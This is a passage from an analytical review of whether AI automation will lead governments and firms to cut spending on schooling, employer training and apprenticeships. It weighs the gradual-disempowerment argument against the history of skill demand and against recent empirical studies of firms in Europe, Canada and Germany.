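Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader version of the argument. They claim that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary, since a government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders, and soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. They treat universal public education as one result of this dependence. They add that schooling could in turn change the state, and give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later.

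In this account, the public becomes less necessary as ministries and companies replace people with AI, without any ruler having to decide to abandon the public. Each ministry or company may have a good reason, such as lower costs or a foreign competitor. A government could share out the profits of AI, but this would not fully solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income when the state needed them less.

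The argument is harder to test than the claims about factories and armies because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society that did not need its people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument leaves out opposition, since people respond to what they expect AI to do, and protest and political movements could change the outcome long before institutions stop needing anyone. This is a reasonable objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but it leaves open what protesters would defend, and a movement to protect jobs or incomes might do little for schools.

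### Whether voters would keep the schools open

Voters in a democracy could insist on schooling. Drago and Laine's own account allows for this. They say that powerful people care about the public because it brings them money and because it can remove them from power. Only the first reason depends directly on the value of people's work.

They reply that the power of the vote, like the tax base, depends on people's work. Leaders have had to respect votes partly because they could not run an economy or an army without the voters. If leaders no longer need voters for either, ignoring an election becomes easier. This argument requires democracy to weaken before governments could close schools against the public's wishes. That could take a long time in countries with strong courts and a free press, and AI would have to replace police and soldiers as well as office workers.

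History gives some support to the view that votes alone did not create mass schooling. England passed its main education laws in 1870 and 1880, before working-class voters became the majority in most counties in 1884. In France, the share of children in primary school doubled in the two decades before nearly all men got the vote in 1848. Aghion and colleagues find that democracy by itself goes with lower investment in education, although democracies increase that investment more than other states do in response to military threats. None of this shows that voters would give up schools they already have.

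But voters might choose to spend the money on something else. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Leonardo Bursztyn, who found that poor voters in Brazil preferred cash payments to more spending on public primary schools. If schooling no longer raised wages, more families might prefer cash, and a government could cut education with its citizens' support. That would depend on how much families value schooling for reasons other than pay.

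### Norway and the institutions that came before the oil

Norway gets part of its income from oil and treats its people very well. It ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

Drago and Laine accept this example but doubt that other countries can copy it. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy, with a capable civil service and little corruption, when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

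This reply limits the argument more than Drago and Laine allow. The rich democracies that pay for most of the schooling in the OECD figures would already have their institutions in place when AI arrives. On this evidence, the danger is greatest where institutions are weak, as Ng also argues.

But Norway is a poor guide to what would happen if AI replaced all workers. Oil supplies less than a third of its government's revenue, and the country still needs its teachers, engineers and soldiers. Its experience suggests that good institutions can withstand large oil revenue while the state still depends on its people, but no country has tested whether they would hold if that dependence ended.

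*AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI-driven growth could enlarge the tax base and let governments spend more on education without raising tax rates. This is consistent with Drago and Laine's claim, which is about governments' incentive to spend rather than the money available. Oman's government had little economic need to invest in its people, but it had the means and a political reason to do so.

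### What happens before AI replaces most work

The argument holds only if AI does nearly everything. Drago and Laine concede that even if only a small fraction of people remain economically useful, states and companies still have a reason to invest in finding and developing talent. A state that needs only a few exceptional engineers may still have to teach almost everyone for some years, rather than just a few in selective schools, because nobody can tell at age five who those engineers will be. English manufacturers argued for universal education partly because they needed it to discover which workers would make good foremen.

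Schooling could even become more valuable for a time. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government's return on schooling would depend on when the collapse came. In the invented example below, which ignores interest, schooling costs €120,000 per child and the government collects 40% of the extra earnings that schooling brings.

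| Case | Extra earnings per year | Years of work | Extra tax over a career | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 40 | 160,000 | +40,000 |
| AI makes educated people more productive | 15,000 | 40 | 240,000 | +120,000 |
| AI does part of what school prepares people for | 5,000 | 40 | 80,000 | −40,000 |
| AI replaces the worker after 20 years | 10,000 | 20 | 80,000 | −40,000 |
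| AI makes the worker more productive, then replaces them after 20 years | 15,000 | 20 | 120,000 | 0 |

A child who starts school at five and work at eighteen will have worked for 20 years by age 38, which is 33 years after starting school. A government that expected AI to replace most workers by then would already have a weak financial case for educating that child, even if wages were still rising. Kulveit and colleagues call cutting investment in advance "anticipatory disinvestment", though they apply the term to firms and individuals.

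Governments are less likely to act so early. A minister who pays for a primary school leaves office long before its pupils pay much tax, so that future revenue can hardly have been the only reason for building it. In Galor and Moav's history, the pressure to fund education came from employers who were short of skilled workers at the time, while in Aghion and colleagues' account it came from a military threat. If those pressures were the causes, spending would fall when employers stopped asking for educated workers, rather than when forecasters first predicted it.

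Drago and Laine want to prolong the period before AI fully replaces human workers as much as possible. They want governments and companies to avert disasters, for example by improving cybersecurity and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that fear does not lead states to concentrate AI in a few hands. They also want them to spread AI widely, favour tools that help people work over systems that replace them, and make institutions more democratic, for example through limits on campaign money and faster courts. For education, they suggest AI tutors for people changing jobs, training in overseeing AI, and new kinds of schools, because they think current schools teach the short, easily graded tasks that AI automates first.

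They also want governments to prepare early for a world in which many people earn little, for instance with a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) likewise argues for acting early, and proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

Drago and Laine do not claim that tools which help people work will keep them economically useful for ever. They hope that, in the long run, each person will have AI agents that act on that person's judgement and knowledge, and that the state will tax the agents' income. This would restore the return on education only if better-educated people earned more from their agents. If agents earned the same whoever owned them, the state would have no financial reason to educate their owners.

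## The case that both will keep investing

People who expect investment in skills to continue give four main reasons. New technology has usually created demand for new expertise, and firms and governments are slow to reorganise. Governments also want schools for purposes other than economic output, and growth from AI could make schools easier to afford.

### Technology and the demand for expertise

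The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe the history of American pay as a race between education and technology. Technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and universities raise the supply. When demand grows faster than supply, the pay gap between educated workers and everyone else widens, which gives families and governments a reason to invest in more schooling. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007), they found that the extra pay of American college graduates fell for much of the twentieth century but had returned to its 1915 level by 2005.

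Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, express the race as an equation:

ln(*w*ₛ / *w*ᵤ) = (*D* − ln(*L*ₛ / *L*ᵤ)) / *σ*

Here *w*ₛ and *w*ᵤ are the wages of college-educated and high-school-educated workers, and *L*ₛ and *L*ᵤ are the amounts of work each group supplies. *D* is employers' relative demand for the college group, and *σ* measures how easily employers can swap one group for the other. They estimate *σ* at about 1.62, so a 10% rise in the relative supply of college workers lowers their pay advantage by about 6%.

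From 1979 to 2017, relative demand for college workers grew by about 3.3% a year and supply by 2.1%. Dividing the difference by 1.62 gives a rise in their relative pay of about 0.7% a year. In the forty years before that, supply grew slightly faster than demand, and their relative pay fell. From 1914 to 2017 as a whole, demand grew by 2.7% a year and supply by 2.6%, so their relative pay was almost the same at the end as at the start.

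The best historical evidence for continued investment is the growth of American schooling during a century of automation. Americans born in 1876 had spent an average of 7.3 years in school by age 30, and those born in 1951 had spent 13.2. Factories, electricity and computers automated a great deal of work over that time, but employers still found uses for nearly all the extra education.

The record is less encouraging for recent decades. Demand for college workers grew 4.2% a year between 1979 and 1999 but 2.3% a year between 1999 and 2017, a slowdown that Autor and colleagues find puzzling. College workers' pay advantage kept growing largely because the supply of graduates also grew more slowly. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz reports that rising returns to education explain 75% of the increase in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 but only 33% of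 the increase between 2000 and 2023.

AI may also favour different workers from earlier technologies. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that better-educated workers still earn more, but that the extra pay associated with exposure to generative AI shrinks as education rises. This is the opposite of what the race between education and technology would lead one to expect. However, the evidence comes from one city early in the technology's spread, and it concerns wages, so it does not show that anyone has cut training.

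Averages for all graduates also hide large differences between occupations. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares American accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two groups whose routine work computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their hourly pay after inflation rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

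Autor and Thompson explain this with a model in which each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that machines do not. Software took over accounting clerks' easier tasks, filing and arithmetic. The remaining tasks were harder, so fewer people qualified and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost their hardest tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could then do the job, and pay fell.

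Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303 occupations by comparing job descriptions written about four decades apart. They measured how much expertise a task needs by how rare and specialised the words describing it are. Their later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), reports that wages rose by 18% when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation. Employment tended to fall in the same occupations.

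This gives firms only some reason to keep training. Accounting clerks' skills became more valuable, but there were half a million fewer clerks to train. The number of inventory clerks grew by nearly a million, but they needed less training than before. The value of expertise in a country could therefore rise while total training fell.

Automating a task can affect beginners and experts differently. Writing standard code is a supporting task for a senior software engineer, who can hand it to AI and spend more time on design, but it is the most expert part of a junior engineer's job. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower entry-level pay in software, but they think it may increase employment by drawing in people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. Garicano, by contrast, predicts that firms will stop hiring juniors. Even if Autor and Thompson are right, the new entrants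 might learn less programming than juniors used to.

Autor and Thompson accept that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere. They expect new institutions to replace the lost early-career training if producing experts is valuable enough, as medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators already do in some professions. Even then, the risk of poaching may deter firms from paying for the training. Some existing arrangements also depend on the learner's routine work, as the surgical residents' training did. If AI does that work, learners or governments would have to pay more.

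Another difficulty is that AI may stop beginners from learning. *The AI Expertise Paradox* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), a reply to Autor, agrees that fields will still need expert judgement but argues that people acquire it by struggling with methods, data and mistakes. AI lets beginners produce good work without that struggle. Employers often promote people on early output, such as legal briefs or published papers, so a beginner who takes the time to learn may fall behind one who relies on AI. Strong demand for experts would not correct this if employers could no longer tell who was becoming one. The reply recommends oral examinations and other assessments that require people to show their reasoning.

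The other part of the argument is that new occupations keep appearing. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that new work creates new kinds of expertise, which are well paid because they are scarce at first. Governments can help create new work. Factory construction during the Second World War seems to have moved local American workers into better-paid and more expert jobs (MIT Stone Center, *What makes new work different from more work?*).

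People who lose their jobs to new technology seldom get the jobs it creates. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. This problem matters more to a firm thinking of retraining its staff than to a state educating children, who have not yet chosen an occupation. Because the new jobs are unknown, a state has reason to teach skills that are useful in many of them.

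This history includes no case of machines replacing people in all work. New tasks keep people in work only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and an AI that could learn any job could learn the new ones too. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that AI, unlike earlier machines, can acquire tacit knowledge. They also offer chess as a warning. Teams of people and computers briefly beat either alone, until the computers improved and the people no longer helped.

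Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. Their confidence about 2030 is enough to justify a two-year training course, but a child who started school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039, close to the years they are less certain about.

### How fast firms and governments change

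Even if AI could do most work, organisations might take decades to use it that way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

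In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. They expect each to move at its own speed, so large economic effects would take decades. They also expect a growing part of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would give firms and schools a reason to keep teaching people how to do the work.

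A delay in AI replacing workers helps investments that pay back quickly more than those that pay back slowly. A firm that expected AI to replace a worker in 20 years could ignore the risk, but a child starting school today would have worked for only about seven years by then. Slow change is therefore a strong reason for firms to keep training workers, but a weaker one for governments that look that far ahead to keep paying for schools.

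The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe may not protect beginners, however. Most arise when an organisation has to change how it works, and a firm can stop hiring juniors without reorganising much at first because its seniors are still there.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI systems attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that expert judgement will remain valuable for some time. But firms tend to give beginners routine work that a senior colleague can check quickly, which is the kind of work AI is improving at fastest. Junior work could therefore disappear quickly even if the economy as a whole changes slowly.

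The Industrial Revolution is a precedent. According to a history that Autor and Thompson quote, factories wiped out the handloom weavers' small workshops quite rapidly after 1815. Working-class living standards began to rise only after about five decades of industrial growth.

Kapoor and colleagues do not treat the delays as permanent, and they want to remove the harmful ones, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs. If they are right about the pace, firms and governments have time to redesign training, but delay alone would not make them do it.

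### Schools with other purposes

States have other reasons to keep children in school. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that governments built mass primary schooling chiefly to teach children to obey, often after civil wars made rulers fear the population. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the government expanded primary schools in the provinces that had rebelled.

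A ruler with this motive would keep schools open whatever people's work was worth. The motive could grow stronger if AI put many people out of work and rulers feared unrest. It could also weaken if, as Drago and Laine expect, AI surveillance gives rulers another way to keep order.

Voters want schools to do more than raise students' future pay. Schools look after children while parents work, bring them together with other children and teach them how their country is governed. The need for child care depends partly on parents having jobs, so it would hold up better if AI did some human work than if it did all of it. The wish for educated citizens does not depend on work.

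Democracies spend more on education than other countries at a similar level of income. *Education spending, economic development, and the size of government* (Millin and colleagues, 2023) compared public spending in up to 193 countries from 1989 to 2015. The table gives its group averages, not adjusted for differences in population, urbanisation or trade.

| Country group | Share of national income, non-democracies | Share of national income, democracies | Share of government budget, non-democracies | Share of government budget, democracies |
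|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 3.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% | 17.0% |
| Lower middle income | 4.2% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| Upper middle income | 4.3% | 4.5% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| High income, outside the 21 long-standing OECD members | 4.2% | 4.5% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| High income, the 21 long-standing OECD members | – | 5.4% | – | 12.2% |

Rich countries without democracy, including oil producers such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, are the closest existing case to the one that Drago and Laine fear. These countries spent 1.1 percentage points less of national income on education than the long-standing OECD members, and 2.0 points less after adjustment. For the other rich democracies, the gap was about 0.8 points with or without adjustment. This fits the view that voters protect school spending, but it also fits the resource curse, because the comparison does not separate the effect of autocracy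 from that of oil. Millin and colleagues describe these differences and do not claim to have found their causes. The rich non-democracies still spent about 4% of national income on education.

However, a school can stay open without teaching advanced skills. A government that wants loyal citizens needs them to read and to know the national story, and parents who want child care may be content with a safe building and kind teachers. Neither purpose requires universities to train enough engineers or doctors. These reasons are therefore strongest for primary schools and weakest for expensive professional education.

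American politicians have tied schools closely to jobs for decades. President Bill Clinton often told voters in the 1990s that "what you earn depends on what you learn". Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) describes how kindergartens then cut back on play to teach academic content, the authorities judged schools by test scores and graduation rates, and high schools expanded college preparation. If the economic reason for schooling disappeared, these are the parts most likely to change.

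Spending could also continue on the wrong skills. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a skill that AI makes easier to teach but less valuable at work, because the paper assumes that AI replaces that skill more readily than others. An education minister who saw only the better results in class would put more money into teaching it. School budgets would hold up, and pupils would get better at a skill that was losing its value in the job market.

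Drago and Laine argue that voters' influence may depend on work. Autor and Thompson add that American politics already treats adults without jobs less generously than those who seem to contribute. They think democracy could face a crisis well before AI does all the work, if the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) fell sharply.

### Whether growth would pay for schools

If AI brings the growth that *AI and the Economy* predicts, schools could receive more money without taking a larger share of national income. Richer countries also tend to spend a larger share of their income on education, as the table shows. Millin and colleagues attribute this not to richer countries valuing education more, but to their ability to collect more tax, since more of their economic activity takes place in registered businesses.

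The link between a country's income and the share it spends on education is weak, though. When Millin and colleagues treated income as a continuous measure, an extra $10,000 per person was associated with spending only about 0.09 percentage points more of national income on education. Being a democracy was associated with spending 0.7 points more, about the same difference as an extra $80,000 per person. Their adjustment for urbanisation may hide part of the effect of income, because richer countries are more urban, but growth alone looks like a poor guarantee of continued investment.

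AI could also weaken one reason that richer countries spend more on education. The economist William Baumol argued that teaching becomes more expensive as a country's economy grows, because rising productivity elsewhere pushes up wages and schools must match them to keep their teachers. Part of the extra spending in rich countries therefore buys the same teaching at a higher price. If AI held wages down or did some of the teaching, this pressure would ease, and education's share of national income could fall without pupils learning less.

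Governments also have to tax the growth. In today's rich economies, workers receive roughly 60% of the income from production, as Autor and Thompson note. In an invented economy with an income of 100, workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. The government takes 35% of wages and 20% of capital income, which gives it 29. If AI raises total income to 130 and the labour share stays at 60%, revenue rises to about 38. If the labour share falls to 30%, revenue rises only to about 32. If it falls to 10%, revenue drops from 29 to about 28, even though the economy is 30% larger.

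A government could avoid this by taxing capital more heavily, but owners of AI companies might be powerful enough to resist and could move some of their income abroad. At least one fiscal model gives reason to doubt that growth from AI would leave more money for education. The fourth argument is therefore strongest where wages still make up much of national income, because governments there also still have an economic reason to pay for schools.

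### Where the three cases disagree

The case for stopping training, the case for neglecting schools and the case for continued investment differ on four points that evidence can test:

1. **Whether automation lowers training.** Garicano and Rayo's model implies that firms train less as AI's output approaches an expert's. The race between education and technology implies that firms which automate will need more skilled people, and German data on firms that use AI can help to show which effect is larger.
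2. **Whether lost junior jobs mean lost training.** They would if people acquire expertise mainly through junior work that firms pay them to do. They need not if universities, residencies or simulators can teach the same things, or if the jobs that disappear taught little.
3. **Whether school budgets follow the need for workers.** Drago and Laine expect governments to cut education when educated people stop bringing in revenue. If order, child care and votes matter more, budgets should hold up even where a state has little need of its people's work.
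4. **Whether oversight skills can survive without ordinary demand for them.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a large part of ordinary jobs, which would keep the skills in use. If AI instead does nearly all of an occupation's work, few people will learn that work well enough to judge AI's results unless somebody pays them to learn it for that purpose.

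## What happened to employer training and apprenticeships when firms automated

Firms that use advanced technology train more than firms that do not. In the survey that Brunello and colleagues use, firms with at least one advanced digital technology spent €320 per employee on training in 2023, while the others spent €180. This gap alone does not show how automation affects training, because the firms with the technology were also larger, averaging 35 employees instead of 21, and larger firms tend to train more anyway.

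Economists therefore often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in training at firms that adopted a technology with the change over the same years at firms that did not, and treats the gap as the technology's effect. If adopters raise their training spending from €300 to €310 per employee while other firms raise theirs from €200 to €230, the estimated effect is minus €20 per employee, even though adopters spend more than before. The method works only if training would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the technology. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether training changed by similar amounts in both groups before adoption.

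### Studies that found less training

Brunello and colleagues applied this method to 11,406 firms in 25 EU countries, the United Kingdom and the United States, using the European Investment Bank's yearly surveys from 2015 to 2023. The bank asked managers how much their firms had spent on training and, from 2018, whether they used certain technologies common in their industry, such as robots, drones or AI. A firm counted as an adopter if it used at least one of them in any part of its business.

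In the year of adoption, training spending per employee barely changed relative to firms that adopted nothing. Two years later it was €27 lower, or 11.3% of what adopters had spent beforehand, and three years later it was €33 lower, or 13.8%. These estimates are imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level. If adoption had no effect, a gap this large would still appear up to one time in ten. Leaving out 2020, when the pandemic made classroom training difficult, gave similar but even less precise results.

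The average combines two opposite changes. Before adoption, 47.4% of adopters spent something on training, and three years later the share was about 7 percentage points higher than it would have been without adoption. But spending per employee at firms that did train was 17.3% lower. Multiplying the two changes gives a fall in average spending of only about 4%, much less than the 13.8% that Brunello and colleagues estimated directly. Estimates from different sets of firms need not match exactly, but the gap is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

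The fall came from a group of technologies made up of AI, internet-connected devices, digital platforms and virtual reality. The effects of robots, drones and 3D printers were small, often positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The survey asked about AI and big-data analytics in a single question, so the result does not isolate AI.

To find out why spending fell, Brunello and colleagues estimated how a firm's output depends on its staff, capital, materials, use of the technology and past training. They assumed that past training loses 17% of its value each year. Both the technology and the training raised output, but extra training raised it less in firms that had the technology, which makes the two substitutes. One possible reason is that the tasks left to people need less skill. Another is that firms find it easier to hire people who already know the technology than to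 teach their own staff.

Brunello and colleagues cite a survey of 1,200 American executives in which 74% planned to use AI to automate tasks over the next few years, but only 3% planned to increase training investment significantly over the same period.

A fall in spending could also mean training had become cheaper. The investment bank's survey did not record how many people each firm trained, so Brunello and colleagues used a survey of more than 20,000 Italian firms in 2010, 2014 and 2017. When a firm's spending per employee changed, the share of its staff in training tended to change in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.64. This suggests lower spending usually means less training, although the Italian data end before most of the adoption in the main study.

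*Do digital technologies complement or substitute employee training?* (2023), from the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA) in Germany, summarises two more encouraging results from an earlier version of the study. First, adopters' total spending on training rose because they took on more staff. If spending per head falls by 13.8%, the total rises only if the workforce grows by more than 16%. Second, spending per head did not fall in countries where governments spend more on training, including subsidies to employers. It fell more where the law gives employees less protection against dismissal, which fits the training rule because a firm earns more from teaching staff it expects to stay longer. But countries with generous public training differ from others in many ways, so the subsidies may not be what prevented the fall.

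Averages per employee don't show which employees lose training. Brunello and colleagues cite a German survey of individuals by Heß, Janssen and Leber (2023), in which workers whose jobs machines could take over were 15 percentage points less likely to take part in training than other workers. People in such jobs often have less schooling and might get less training anyway, so the result depends on how well the researchers allowed for those differences. The gap is still worrying because these workers are the most likely to need new skills, and employers have little reason to train workers they don't expect to keep.

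Automation can also remove the tasks that require the most training. Andy Feng and Georg Graetz distinguish between how hard it is to build a machine for a task, which determines what the machine costs, and how much training a person needs to do the task. Suppose a machine costs €20 an hour for either of two tasks. Workers who need no training do one task for €15 an hour, while trained workers do the other for €30. The firm automates the trained workers' task because doing so saves €10 an hour.

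In Feng and Graetz's theory, automation reduces the number of middle-wage jobs relative to high-wage and low-wage ones. Low-wage tasks cost too little to be worth automating, and the best-paid ones are too hard to automate. The theory fits American data from 1980 to 2008, although it concerns which jobs survive rather than how much firms train the people in them. An AI system that made many tasks equally easy to automate would strengthen the pattern, since the saving from automating a task would then depend mostly on wages.

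### Studies that found more training

*Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training* (Muehlemann, 2025) summarises three other studies, which found that new technology led firms to train more. Bartel and colleagues (2007) found that computer-controlled machine tools raised the skills workers needed and that firms invested in training to match. Gathmann and colleagues (2024) found that German firms that bought digital technology during the pandemic reported new training needs, in areas such as leadership and IT, and then trained their staff more.

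A study by Caselli and colleagues (2024) suggests that firms train people in whatever the technology requires. Italian firms that invested in information technology gave more IT training and signed more apprenticeship contracts. Those that invested in technology for their operations gave more training in specific tasks and less in IT.

*The Employment Consequences of Robots* uses Canadian customs records to identify firms that bought robots, which works because Canada makes hardly any robots itself. It combines these records with a government survey of 3,981 businesses from 2001 to 2006. The law required employers to answer, and about 90% did, so the sample is unlikely to include only firms with good training to report.

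Firms that invested in robots became more likely to give professional training and training in computer hardware, and less likely to train people on other equipment. Robot investment had no clear link with apprenticeships, induction for new staff, or courses in teamwork and problem-solving. The survey recorded only whether a firm gave each kind of training, so a two-hour course for one person counted as much as a year of lessons for everyone.

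The same firms hired more ordinary staff and had fewer managers. They also became more likely to recruit managers from outside, so some firms were paying for more courses while relying less on promoting their own people.

### German firms that adopted AI

Muehlemann's own study is more directly about AI. It uses a survey of about 3,000 German workplaces a year from 2019 to 2023. Over those years, the share using AI rose from 4% to 6.1% among firms with fewer than 250 employees and from 10% to 24% among larger ones. Muehlemann compared firms that adopted AI and kept using it with firms that never adopted it, allowing for different trends by industry, firm size and union agreement coverage.

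| Outcome after adopting AI | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm trains apprentices | −1.0 percentage points | No |
| New apprentices, in firms that train them | +14% | Yes |
| Firm supports continuing training | +4.1 points | Yes |
| Share of employees in continuing training | +1.9 points | No |
| High-skilled staff as a share of trainees, average effect | +1.7 points | No |
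| High-skilled staff as a share of trainees, third year after adoption | +9.5 points | Yes |

The rise in apprentices appeared in the year of adoption and lasted for two more years, but by the third year it was no longer statistically significant. Muehlemann offers several explanations. AI may create tasks that need new skills, and German firms that struggle to hire skilled people have reason to train their own. Apprentices are also cheap to train in Germany, where the state pays for the vocational schools and apprentices earn much less than qualified workers. In 2020, 39.5% of firms that used AI checked regularly whether to add new content to their apprenticeships, compared with 16.9% of other firms.

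The 14% gain does not show that AI raised the total number of apprentices, because fewer firms may have trained any. The estimated effect on the share of firms training apprentices is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 4 percentage points. If about 30% of firms would otherwise have trained apprentices, a fall that large would cancel the gain. The estimates also became more negative with each year after adoption, though never significantly so. In the raw data, the share of AI-using firms that trained apprentices fell from 34.4% in 2022 to 11.9% in 2023, while it stayed at about 18% among other firms. Only 181 AI-using firms answered the 2023 survey, and new adopters join the group every year, so the drop may reflect a change in which firms were in the sample.

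The shift in training towards high-skilled staff is also hard to interpret. At firms using AI, these employees made up 51.4% of trainees in 2023, up from 40.7% in 2019, but they were also 52.6% of all staff in 2023, so their share of trainees roughly matched their share of the workforce. Muehlemann found no significant change in the kinds of people firms hired or lost after adopting AI, which suggests that changes in workforce composition do not explain the whole shift. A firm could keep its training budget intact and still train fewer people in simpler jobs, which would be consistent with the German survey of exposed workers.

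Muehlemann does not claim that AI caused the increase in apprentices. A new chief executive who cared about both technology and skills could produce the same pattern. The main results also leave out firms that tried AI and gave it up, and in 2023 nearly one in ten large firms stopped using it. An older statistical method that includes these firms gives a rise of about 7% instead of 14%.

The AI in the study mostly predates today's systems, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. The survey asked about machine learning, such as deep learning and pattern recognition, in areas including maintenance, purchasing and personnel. Software that spots a faulty part on a production line takes over much less of a beginner's work than a system that can write a contract or a computer program. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 took on about a third more apprentices, which Muehlemann thinks might reflect the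 arrival of language models, but the study followed them only for that year.

The German results therefore count against the idea that any automation leads firms to train less. They are weaker evidence against Garicano and Rayo's prediction, which depends on AI coming close to expert ability. The firms in Muehlemann's study had not reached that point, and the apprentices they took on were still useful.

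### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once one compares what each study measured.

| Study | Technology | Measure of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunello and colleagues | AI, connected devices, platforms, virtual reality | Spending per employee | Lower |
| Brunello and colleagues | Robots, drones, 3D printers | Spending per employee | No clear change |
| Brunello and colleagues | Any of these | Whether the firm spends anything | More firms do |
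| *The Employment Consequences of Robots* | Robots | Whether the firm gives seven kinds of training | Two kinds more common, one less |
| Muehlemann | AI | Whether the firm supports continuing training | More firms do |
| Muehlemann | AI | Number of new apprentices | Higher in firms that train them |

Firms that adopt new technology are usually more likely to offer at least some training. Brunello and colleagues and Muehlemann both found that adoption raised the share of firms that train by about 4 percentage points, in the first year for Brunello and colleagues and on average over later years for Muehlemann. The clearest fall is in training spending per employee. A firm that buys a new system and sends three people on a course counts as a firm that trains, but its spending per employee may be low.

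The type of technology explains more. A machine tool or robot needs an operator, and the firm has to teach someone to program and repair it. Software can often do a task without anyone learning much, or guide an untrained person through it. This would explain why robots left training spending unchanged in Europe and were associated with more technical training in Canada, while AI and digital platforms were associated with lower training spending. It is less clear why AI in Germany was associated with more apprentices.

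Public funding could partly explain why the results of Brunello and colleagues differ from Muehlemann's. A German firm does not pay for its apprentices' vocational school, but it usually pays for courses for its existing staff, so it could cut one kind of training and expand the other. A survey of training budgets might also miss most of the cost of an apprentice, since much of it is the apprentice's pay and the trainers' time. Both sets of results could therefore be right about the same firm.

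Results also depend on which workers are counted. Average training per employee falls when a firm hires many people who do not need courses, even if nobody's training is cut. The average can also hide a shift in training from clerks to engineers. Research that follows individual workers as their firm adopts AI would settle more than another survey of training budgets, and Muehlemann calls for data that link employers to their employees for this reason.

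### Whether training protects workers from automation

If training helps people keep their place when machines take over tasks, workers have a reason to want it even when their employer does not. Falck, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Firm Training, Automation, and Wages*, using data on more than 90,000 workers in 37 industrialised countries. They estimated each worker's risk of automation from the tasks the worker did, because people with the same job title may do quite different work. They compared workers who had received training from their firm with similar workers in the same occupation and industry who had not, taking account of numeracy test scores as a rough measure of ability.

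Workers with training had an automation risk 3.8 percentage points lower than workers without it, a difference of about 8% of the average risk. They also earned more, and their lower automation risk accounted for 15% of the wage gain. The results were similar for men and women and across ages and education levels.

Trained workers may appear safer partly because firms avoid training people whose jobs they expect to automate, as the German survey of individuals suggests. Comparing people within the same occupation reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a manager may choose to train the person already doing the harder tasks. The measure also describes what people do at work, not whether they later lose their jobs. The reduction in risk is small, and a worker whose risk falls from 50% to 46% is still in an occupation that machines could largely take over.

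Under the training rule, the worker's wage gain also reduces the firm's return, so an employer could find that a course isn't worth buying even if the worker would benefit greatly from it.

### Apprenticeship numbers since generative AI

Unlike most of the firm studies, current apprenticeship counts cover the years since ChatGPT's release. But they cannot isolate the effect of AI, because they also reflect the economy, public funding and the number of young people.

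The IAB (2026), the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, reports that German employers offered about 530,000 apprenticeship places in the year to September 2025, 4.6% fewer than a year earlier and 8.8% fewer than in 2019. They signed about 476,000 new contracts, over 49,000 fewer than in 2019. About 40,000 applicants had not found a place, the most since comparable records began in 2009. Firms kept 75% of the apprentices who qualified, down from a record 79% in 2024, although the number they kept rose slightly because more people qualified.

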